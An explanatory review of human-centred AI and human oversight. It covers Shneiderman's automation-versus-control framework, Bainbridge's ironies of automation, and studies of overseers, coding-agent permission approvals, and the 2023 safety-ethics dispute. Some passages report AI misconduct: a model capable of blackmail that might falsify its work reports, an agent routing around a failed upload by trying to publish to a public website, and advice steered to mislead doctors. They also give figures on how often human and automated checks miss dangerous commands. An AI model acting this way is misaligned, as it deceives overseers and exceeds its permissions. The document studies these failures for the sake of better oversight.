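Sheridan and two colleagues refined the scheme in 2000 by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine might do all of the first stage and none of the last. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the original levels more seriously than he expected. The car industry still uses a similar scale for self-driving cars, which runs from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere.

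### Control and automation as separate dimensions

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejected the assumption that more automation must mean less human control, which he admitted his own textbook had repeated. He replaced the single scale from human control to automation with two axes, one for how much the computer does automatically and the other for how much control the person has.

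A digital camera combines a high level of automation with a high level of human control. It adjusts the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, but the photographer sees the picture before taking it. If the camera focuses on a bush, she can touch the face of the person behind it on the screen to change the focus. An airbag is highly automatic and gives the driver almost no control, because a crash leaves no time for a decision. A bicycle has little automation and gives the rider a lot of control, which many riders want because they enjoy the skill.

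Shneiderman accepts low human control when a machine must act fast, or when engineers understand the task well and conditions are predictable. In life-critical cases such as airbags and pacemakers, he expects very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. Complex tasks that people understand poorly need both high automation and high human control. He illustrates the four combinations of high or low automation and control with devices that give pain relief to hospital patients.

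| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose; a lock prevents another for 6 to 10 minutes | The patient squeezes a trigger; sensors and machine learning set a safe dose, and the device explains any limit |
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The machine varies the dose using the time of day, activity and body sensors |

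The fully automatic machine cannot measure the patient's pain, while the patient does not know how much morphine is safe. The design at the top right therefore lets the patient decide when to ask for relief and has the machine limit the dose. It also includes a hospital control centre that monitors hundreds of devices and reviews their records. The patient has some control, but other people have set the maximum dose.

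Too much automation and too much human control both cause accidents. Shneiderman's example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with an automatic system that relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. Aircraft also have a safeguard against too much human control, a lock that stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a review of the field, likewise treats over-automation and over-control as separate failures with different risks.

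The framework is easier to draw than to apply because it has no units, and Shneiderman called for objective measures of control and autonomy. He gives the lift as an example of high control, since passengers choose a floor and can see where the lift is. But they have no say over its speed or the order of its stops, so another designer could reasonably rate their control as low. The rating depends on whether "control" means choosing the result, directing the steps or being able to intervene. When a machine works alone for a long time, a person can have one of these kinds of control without the others.

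### Tools, records and organisations

In his 1997 debates with Pattie Maes, Shneiderman preferred interfaces that users control directly over software agents that act for them. He has since extended that preference to the way people talk about AI. He wants designers to build "supertools" and "active appliances", and he rejects descriptions of computers as teammates, partners or collaborators. His main reason is that people are responsible for what happens when they use a machine, so they need to be able to predict what it will do. A designer who thinks of the machine as a colleague may neglect that need. He also objected to an IBM design guide that said a system should "endear itself to the user".

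In his essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman applies the idea to older people living at home. A conventional AI project might build a robot to clear the dinner table. He would instead put a small dishwasher in or beside the table, so that an older person could slide the plates in without help. The dishwasher suits someone who can still lift a plate and wants to stay independent, but someone who cannot lift one may feel more in control with the robot.

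In addition to good interfaces, he wants every robot to have the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct failures and near misses. Such records have already proved useful in finance, where trading algorithms have caused crashes that lost billions of dollars within minutes. Market managers with adequate logs could often repair the damage.

Records help only if an organisation acts on them, so Shneiderman also writes about safety culture. He says managers should invite reports of problems, have review boards study failures and near misses, and publish what went wrong. He also wants outside bodies to check the organisation, including regulators, professional associations, accounting firms that could audit AI systems, and insurers that would compensate people for failures. His 2022 summary refers to fifteen recommendations for software teams, managers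 and independent overseers.

He suggested the slogan "Humans in the group; computers in the loop", which reverses "human in the loop", a phrase he disliked. In his version, people work with supervisors, colleagues and staff, and bring in a computer when it helps them.

San Francisco's school district used AI in roughly this way when it changed its start times. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, Lian and colleagues built a system that let officials explore thousands of near-optimal timetables instead of the single one an ordinary optimiser would have produced. The officials could weigh bus costs against policy limits and the wishes of the people affected. The new schedule saves $5 million a year. The same article describes an automated investment adviser that monitors a portfolio and recommends changes but leaves the decision to the investor.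 Users earned higher returns and lost very little by keeping the final say. In both cases, people had time to think before a decision took effect.

### Agents that work for hours unattended

A photographer is present when the camera makes its adjustments, but AI agents can work on a long task, such as writing software or handling correspondence, while nobody is watching.

If the welfare agency sets an agent to read 2,000 claims overnight and write to everyone whose papers seem incomplete, several of Shneiderman's rules for interfaces still work. The supervisor can state what she wants, revise it later, and read a report in the morning of what the agent has done. But he also asks for a continuous display, which doesn't help her while she is asleep, and for actions that users can quickly reverse. She can delete a draft letter, but not undo the harm if a letter has already led an eligible claimant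 to give up. Checking all 2,000 claims would take her more than eight hours at 15 seconds each.

One of Shneiderman's own examples, the control rooms for NASA's Mars rovers, suggests how people could keep control anyway. A radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so operators cannot steer a rover as they would a car. They send a set of instructions and study the results before sending more. This gives them a great deal of control over where the rover goes and what it examines, without directing each turn of the wheels. The welfare agency could similarly let its agent draft letters but not send them. The supervisor would then examine the unusual ones and a sample of the rest.

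In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) gives a philosophical defence of calling AI a tool. Margaryan defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention, and can regulate and reflect on its own conduct. Margaryan argues that current machines cannot do these things, so calling them agents draws attention away from the people who design and control them. Margaryan is responding to the historian Yuval Harari, who called AI the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself, and warned that it could take power away from people.

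Harari and Margaryan mean different things by "agent". The welfare agency's letter-writing program is an agent in the computer scientist's sense, whether or not it has intentions. Margaryan has a good argument for holding the agency responsible for the letters, but this does not mean that anyone there could have stopped a bad one.

The best evidence against high human control over such systems concerns the people supervising them. Shneiderman acknowledged that people find it hard to stay vigilant when they seldom have to act, and that they lose skills they will need if the automation fails. Both problems get worse the longer a system works without help. A flight recorder is also a less certain remedy for these systems than for aircraft, because an aircraft has no goal that a false record would serve. A model capable of blackmail, as in the tests Russell cited, might also write a misleading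 report of its overnight work. A separate program could log every action, and its log would be harder to falsify, but somebody would still have to read it.

For some work, people can therefore keep a high level of control over a highly automated agent for many hours. The agent has to be able to hold back any step that people cannot undo, and checking the result has to take much less effort than producing it. Software with good tests may meet both conditions, and the agency's letters meet them if the agent only drafts. Where these conditions fail, the supervisor controls little beyond the initial goal and perhaps an off switch. Shneiderman's framework would classify an agent doing poorly understood work with so little human control as excessively automated. The framework gives a reason not to use such an agent but no method for controlling it.

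### Evidence from doctors and sales staff

Good controls do not help much if the designers have chosen the wrong task. The computer scientists Krzysztof Gajos and Finale Doshi-Velez spent several years developing a system to help doctors prescribe antidepressants to patients for whom earlier drugs had failed. They worked on how to explain its suggestions, but the doctors did not become more accurate. In Harvard Gazette's *How to reject mediocrity* (2026), Gajos recalls the doctors realising that the tool was distracting them from the patient. Doctors made the most difference by talking to patients about their options and getting them invested in the treatment. The researchers concluded that the system should support that conversation by listing promising drugs and their side effects. Both have since co-founded a centre for human-centred AI at Harvard.

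In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first published online in 2025), Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues report a field experiment in the sales force of a multinational pharmaceutical company on how an employer introduces an AI tool. One group of sales staff worked as usual. A second had a standard version of the AI system, and a third had the same system with working arrangements that suited each person's way of thinking.

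Krakowski and colleagues used a distinction from the psychology of work to class people as adaptors, who like to solve problems within an established structure, or innovators, who prefer to change it. They adjusted work procedures, authority to make decisions, training and incentives to fit these styles.

| Group | Sales meetings | Sales |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tailored AI | +40% | +16% |
| Standard AI | −20% | −20% |

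These figures come from Stockholm School of Economics' *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent*, which adds that the rise in sales grew over time. Surprisingly, people with the standard system did worse than those with no AI. Interviews and similar evidence suggested that the standard arrangements had left staff with conflicting or unclear roles. Tailoring also led people to use the system more, which explains part of the gain, according to the University of Geneva's *Human-Centered AI Enhances Performance Through Tailored Interaction*. Ju and Aral's *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) likewise found that the match between person and machine matters, in a randomised experiment with 1,258 people who made advertisements with AI agents.

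The pharmaceutical experiment had a control group and measured real sales, so it is much stronger evidence than a survey of whether staff liked the tool. It supports the sociotechnical claim that whether a system helps can depend on the arrangements around it. It does not test Shneiderman's framework, because authority to decide was only one of four things that changed together, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. It also covers only one company and one kind of work.

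Krakowski describes the approach as adapting AI to people instead of the reverse. The people were the sales staff, and the measure of success was the company's. Selling more of a drug may or may not be good for the patients who take it. Gajos makes a related point that in medicine and teaching, a 5 per cent gain in accuracy or speed often doesn't make patients healthier or children better educated.

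### Disputes over the word "human"

"Human-centred AI" is an ambiguous term. The humans can be sales staff, patients or schoolchildren, and *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* finds four themes under the label: supporting human skills without displacing them or violating rights, building systems with values such as transparency, building machines that match human performance, and using psychological methods to study machines. The first and third can conflict, as when a hospital installs a system that reads scans as well as a radiologist and then dismisses its radiologists. Stanford's founding principles include versions of both themes.

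Shneiderman accepts vague principles such as "AI systems must be transparent", but argues that software engineers also need specific examples and criteria to know when they have done a good job. His framework supplies examples but not yet measurements, and others who use the term "human-centred AI" don't have to follow his definition.

Guest's more basic objection is that all AI already involves human cognition, so putting people at the centre cannot distinguish one kind of AI from another. Guest focuses instead on how a particular machine relates to a particular person's mental work. An adult who knows arithmetic loses no skill by using a calculator, but a child who has not learned to add may never learn if the calculator always does it. The calculator is equally automatic and equally under the user's control in both cases, so Shneiderman's two dimensions do not separate them. Guest also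 points to workers whom users never see, such as those who refine a chatbot's answers. A user can have excellent control over a chatbot without knowing that these people exist.

Shneiderman had listed the loss of skill as an unsolved problem, and the Harvard centre has made it a central one. Its co-founder Elena Glassman says products can feel magical in the moment while weakening people's knowledge over time. She wants to find out which designs help or harm users in the long term and turn the results into guidance for designers. This approach accepts Guest's point about the child and the calculator and makes it a subject for experiments. It does less for the hidden workers, because their pay and conditions do not depend on the user's interface.

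*Making sense of the ‘Human’ in human‑centered AI* (2025) criticises how the field's best-known writings portray people. Two of the five features it identifies are individualism and universalism, which roughly means treating people as separate individuals who are much the same everywhere. The article contrasts this with the work of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought human life was essentially political. For Arendt, people show who they are by speaking and acting among others who differ from them. A design that gives each user more control can leave out this side of life entirely, because users don't have to settle anything with one another.

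Landay's view at Stanford HAI answers part of the criticism. He says that AI affects people other than its direct users, so designers must work for the user, the community and society at the same time. Shneiderman doesn't treat people as isolated either. His slogan puts humans "in the group", and he suggests using algorithms to match volunteers who deliver meals with the older people who receive them, partly for companionship.

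But a system can be designed for a community without the community making the decisions. Shneiderman's groups are mostly workplaces with managers and staff, where somebody has already chosen the system's purpose. In San Francisco, officials chose among timetables, and the other people affected had their preferences taken into account. The Lucas Aerospace workers of the 1970s had wanted more than that, and their plan also covered what the company should make.

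## Tests of people who oversee AI decisions, from 2021

A welfare agency that lets caseworkers overrule a score expects them to overrule it when it is wrong and accept it when it is right. Article 14 of the EU AI Act rests on the same expectation, as does the off-switch game, in which a robot waits for a person's verdict because she has information it lacks. Researchers have now tested many such overseers, with mostly discouraging results, and the best explanation of why the job is so hard dates from 1983.

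### The work that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that when designers think the operators of industrial plants are unreliable, they automate everything they can and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operators then have to watch the system and take over when it fails.

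Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again, and has to step in when something has gone wrong and the task is harder than usual. Operators also need time to learn what the plant is doing, and those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day depended on skills their operators had learned before automation, which the next generation would not have.

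Watching is no easier, because after about half an hour even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge thought it a more serious irony that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She called this "an impossible task" when the computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, and does so faster, because the operator can then judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable.

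The paper's remedies require money or reduce efficiency. Operators could control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. A computer could work at a speed and by methods that people can follow, even if better methods exist. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they get the least practice. In the welfare office, a caseworker who sees only the claims the system flags might gradually forget what an ordinary claim looks like.

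Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a caseworker ignores an obvious forgery in a claim with a low score. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's advice against the evidence, as when a caseworker stops a payment because of a high score even though every payslip is in order. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Telling caseworkers to be more sceptical could therefore reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion.

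### Green's review of 41 policies

Ben Green of the University of Michigan looked for the evidence behind government rules on human oversight. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals from around the world and found three approaches to oversight.

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
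|---|---:|---|
| Restrict decisions that a machine makes alone | 20 | An agency can escape the rule by adding a person who approves everything |
| Insist that staff keep their discretion | 14 | People tend to overrule algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No document defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients are hard to achieve or do little good |

Officers in London who used live face recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode risk-scoring tools, but mainly to detain people the tools had recommended for release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Overriding a score is not necessarily a mistake, because the judge may know something it leaves out, but that does not easily explain a racial pattern. Green also cites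 a more encouraging case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Green also criticizes these policies for making bad systems look acceptable. An agency can buy a faulty tool, point to the employee who has the final say, and blame that employee when something goes wrong. Green proposes requiring an agency to first justify the system in writing, with evidence that its form of human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the system without approval. A system that violates fundamental rights would fail at the first stage, no matter who oversaw it.

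Green uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement about a single decision. In the terms of the EU's expert group, Green's criticism applies to the human in the loop, while the proposal would give more work to the human in command, who decides whether to use the system at all. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers argue for a similar requirement in EU law. In their experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

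### Why a pair can beat the person and lose to the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It draws 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. To put accuracy, error and quality on one scale, the paper uses Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

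| What the pair is compared with | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---:|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when the task is to choose among options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, when the task is to create something | +0.19 |
| The better of the two, when the person is better alone | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when the AI is better alone | −0.54 |

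The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although it differs reliably from the loss on tasks that involved making a choice. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a caseworker does.

In one experiment, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with help.

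The result depends on how many of the machine's mistakes a person corrects and how many of its right answers she spoils. If *a* is the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of its mistakes that she corrects and *s* the share of its right answers that she spoils, then:

accuracy of the pair = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*

Out of 100 hotel reviews, the AI judged 73 correctly. People working with the AI got 69 right, so they overruled four more of its right answers than its wrong ones. For example, they might have corrected 8 of its 27 mistakes and overruled 12 of its 73 right answers. In the bird task, they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

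Oversight gets harder as machines improve. By the same formula, a person raises the machine's accuracy only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the machine is right 73 per cent of the time, she must be more than 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. At 95 per cent accuracy that ratio must exceed 19, and at 99 per cent it must exceed 99. The off-switch game has the same structure, which is why a robot that was 60 per cent sure stopped gaining from a person's advice once she erred 40 per cent of the time.

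This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly stopping a payment does far more harm than wrongly making one, the agency might reasonably accept several needless corrections for each family a caseworker saves from hardship. The comparison matters too. If the law requires a human decision, the agency has to choose between caseworkers with the score and caseworkers without it, and the average result of +0.64 supports giving them the score.

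Later AI systems have not removed the problem. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, but the difference could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, present a new review of experiments with generative AI. AI agents did most of the work, and the review will update itself as more experiments appear. By October 2026 it included 420 papers. Pairs of people and AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35).

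The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. The human checks on the agents' work were also small, covering 30 papers at each stage. Even so, the two reviews share almost no studies and reach the same main result. Their findings on explanations differ. Explanations made no measurable difference in the first review but were associated with better human performance in the second. In the second review, pairs also did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work may be sounder than having a person check a complete answer, although this was not a controlled comparison.

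Investors using real money seem to have the same difficulty. Swedroe, in *AI Meets DIY*, describes a study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman of 3,141 conversations between investors and an AI adviser in 2024. Each additional message from an investor was associated with a 2.1 per cent fall in the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, over the following two quarters. The portfolios that investors chose to buy also did worse on this measure than those they ignored. Investors who wrote more may have differed in other ways, and two quarters is a short time. The users of the automated adviser in the previous section lost very little by keeping the final say, so the results may depend heavily on what an adviser lets people change.

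### Discriminatory advice and unfair grades

People oversee AI decisions partly to improve accuracy, and the AI Act's oversight rules are also meant to protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight could prevent discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

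The applicants were 528 members of the public who had added up numbers under a time limit and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, chose whom to hire or lend to, and was paid according to how a chosen applicant had performed. One group decided without AI advice. Another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

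The warning made no difference to how often people took the advice. According to Gaudeul and colleagues' conference summary, they followed it in 55 per cent of cases, whether it came from the fair system or the discriminatory one. People choosing between two applicants would often agree with the AI by chance, so they were hardly obeying it blindly. But their oversight did not prevent the discriminatory system from discriminating.

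The fair AI reduced bias between men and women but not between Germans and Italians. Most professionals preferred applicants of their own nationality and overrode the fair system to follow those preferences, which shows that human oversight can reintroduce discrimination. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that oversight has to cover the whole system, including the organisation's culture and continuous checks on outcomes. It also recommends showing decision-makers data on their own biases. The evidence is still thin, and Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies of hiring compare the fairness of people, AI and the two together.

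In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a simpler task. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a list marking each of the five answers as right or wrong. The teachers only had to count to see that the grade should have been 8 or, in other cases, 2. Half of them read that a colleague had given the grade, and half read that an AI had.

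When the grade teachers were shown was too low and labelled as a colleague's, their own grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair one. Labelling it as an AI's widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. When the grade was too high, the label made no clear difference. Younger, highly educated and technically confident teachers deferred most. The effect is modest, since teachers reduced the error by about half whatever the label, and no real student's grade was at stake. But harsh errors hurt the person being judged, and if caseworkers behave like these teachers, wrongful refusals would be the mistakes they are least likely to correct.

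Experience on the job may not correct this. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into those sensitive to a medicine and those not. The doctors saw how each patient responded, which was enough to work out that the two groups were the same, but they still struggled to learn this. Spatola (2026) found that the form of assistance also matters. In the experiments in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, tools that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time. When the tools later made mistakes, people missed even obvious ones.

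Warnings sometimes help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who knew in advance that the AI could be wrong took on less of its bias. Afterwards, 93 per cent of them said they had noticed errors, compared with 82 per cent of the others. The Commission's professionals were warned about discrimination but followed the advice as often as everyone else. Overseers may find it easier to act on a warning about factual errors than on one about a preference they partly share.

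### Approving what AI agents do

Caseworkers and teachers check an AI's conclusions, but people who use AI agents also have to approve actions, often many in an hour. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and Anthropic has records of how people responded.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

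That would move the user from in the loop to on the loop, which could be sensible. But users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections, and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much, so more interruptions do not show that users were catching dangerous actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than from growing trust.

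Anthropic also looked at nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude classified the actions from limited context. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on the most complex. In Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest. This resembles Russell's proposal that machines should ask when they are unsure what people want, but the behaviour does not come from solving an assistance game, and the agent may not ask at the right moments.

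Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment on whether people notice dangerous requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, gave them programming work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused only six of the commands it let through, so a person and the check together would have stopped 89.6 per cent.

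Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the automated check, so it had a commercial interest in them. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, and a full assessment would measure how often the check stops harmless ones. But the decline over a session fits Bainbridge's account of attention, and the gap is too wide to attribute easily to the artificial conditions.

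Ordinary users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, which is not alarming in itself because most requests are harmless. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent shows them before starting work. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is unsafe, but they are evidently reading it. A plan describes the work in terms the user understands and comes when she is already thinking about the task. Bainbridge thought people could check a fast machine only by judging whether its decisions were acceptable overall, and a plan suits that kind of check.

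*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31 the request contained too little information. For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code is in that file to run, but the request does not show the code.

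For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An action such as reading a password file may leave no trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code would not reveal it. Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices approved actions without looking closely more often than those who did not. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half wanted limits on what an agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its actions. These resemble the features that Shneiderman recommends.

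Refusing a request does not always stop an agent either, because agents look for another way to finish the task. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public website. The automated check blocked it. Such a check serves the same purpose as Bainbridge's alarm and raises the same question of who will notice when it fails. The check missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and a user who no longer sees requests is unlikely to catch those. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

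### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs information that isn't already in the AI's verdict. Google DeepMind's fact-checkers improved when they saw the evidence an AI had found without its conclusion. A caseworker likewise needs the payslips and the claimant's own account, not just a score and the reasons for it. Like the raters who train AI models, she needs enough time to read the material. She also needs a caseload small enough that she is still paying attention at the last case. Her authority has to hold when her manager disagrees, since the professionals in the Commission's study put their company first. She also has to be competent at the task and keep practising it, or she will not know which of the AI's answers to doubt.

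The agency could check whether it has provided all this by putting claims with known errors into the caseworkers' files and counting how many errors they correct and how many sound decisions they wrongly change. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it, so the agency would do better to use only a few such claims or keep them for training. Article 14 sets no minimum score for such a test. Green's proposal would let the public reject a system whose overseers had never taken such a test.

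For human-centred AI, these results weaken the case for relying on a reviewer at the end of the process as the main protection for people's rights. A reviewer is still useful, because a claimant may value a hearing from someone who can explain a refusal and answer for it, and accuracy experiments do not measure that. But protection against discrimination or a badly chosen objective has to come mostly from the system's design, the monitoring of its results across many cases, and the decision whether to buy it.

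The results help estimate how much a robot gains by waiting for a fallible person's decision, which the theory of human-compatible AI leaves open. In the off-switch example, waiting for a person who made no mistakes raised the robot's expected value by 4. If she caught bad actions only as often as Anthropic's testers did, and never blocked a good one, waiting would add about 0.5. A machine willing to accept correction would then be only slightly safer than one that is not, because the person would seldom correct it.

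The gain could be smaller still if the machine influences the person who is supposed to correct it. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 experiment in which 225 doctors received advice on written intensive-care cases. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, doctors made a harmful decision 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent when the advice was sound. Only two doctors noticed the manipulation, although all of them had the authority to reject the advice and the medical training to judge it.

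## The quarrel of 2023 and the measured distance between the two communities

Researchers in both agendas need to know whether a doctor or a programmer will notice an AI's mistakes. Since the mid-2010s, though, they have argued about which of AI's dangers deserve attention first, and in 2023 the argument became public and bitter. Several teams have since studied how far apart the two sides are by examining who writes papers with whom, and who mentions whom, in the neighbouring fields of AI safety and AI ethics.

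### Attempts at reconciliation, 2018 to 2022

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made the central complaint in a 2016 New York Times article. She wrote that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars and distracted from the sexism and racism that developers were already building into algorithms. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared fear of advanced AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars".

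Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called people who shared these views "presentists" and their opponents "futurists". Many futurists argue that if every life counts equally, future lives count too, and there could be far more of them than there are people alive today. Longtermism is the view that effects on those future people should weigh heavily in present decisions. Baum found it ironic that belief in equality, which also motivates opposition to racial bias, can lead a strict futurist to ignore biased prison sentences because they have little effect on the distant future.

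Baum proposed a new dividing line between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists in the second group could work together on professional norms, on technical methods that make any AI more beneficial, and on policy. Baum expected that they would often do best to emphasise near-term AI, because most researchers and officials were more interested in it. The scheme has no obvious place for companies that develop AI for profit, which became the critics' main target in 2023.

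Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that each side could benefit from the other. Research directions, policies and collaborations that begin with today's problems could strongly affect long-term outcomes, and people working on those problems could use the long-term researchers' forecasts and contingency plans.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, blamed part of the hostility on the labels. They found that "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up four separate choices:

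- **Capabilities:** whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects or effects far in the future
- **Certainty:** whether to study well-understood problems or speculative ones
- **Extremity:** whether to study effects of every size or give priority to very large ones

Current technology can have long-term effects. If a welfare agency's scoring system wrongly refuses claims and deepens poverty in one district, the effects could last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such effects. They also gave an example of two people arguing past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument did not require it to arrive soon. The real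 disagreement was over whether work on the problem was important and feasible now.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) examined the neglected link between present-day AI and existential risk. It argued that present-day AI could make other existential risks worse, even if nobody builds a superintelligence. For instance, a system that spreads false information might make it harder for a country to respond to a deadly pandemic. *Bridging the gap* borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. For example, a trade union and a safety researcher could both back compulsory audits without agreeing on whether AI could cause human extinction.

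Members of the EU's expert group had already found such agreements hard to reach in 2019, when they disputed a footnote. ChatGPT's release then brought the argument to a much larger audience.

### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn had co-founded, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, and the total later passed 31,000.

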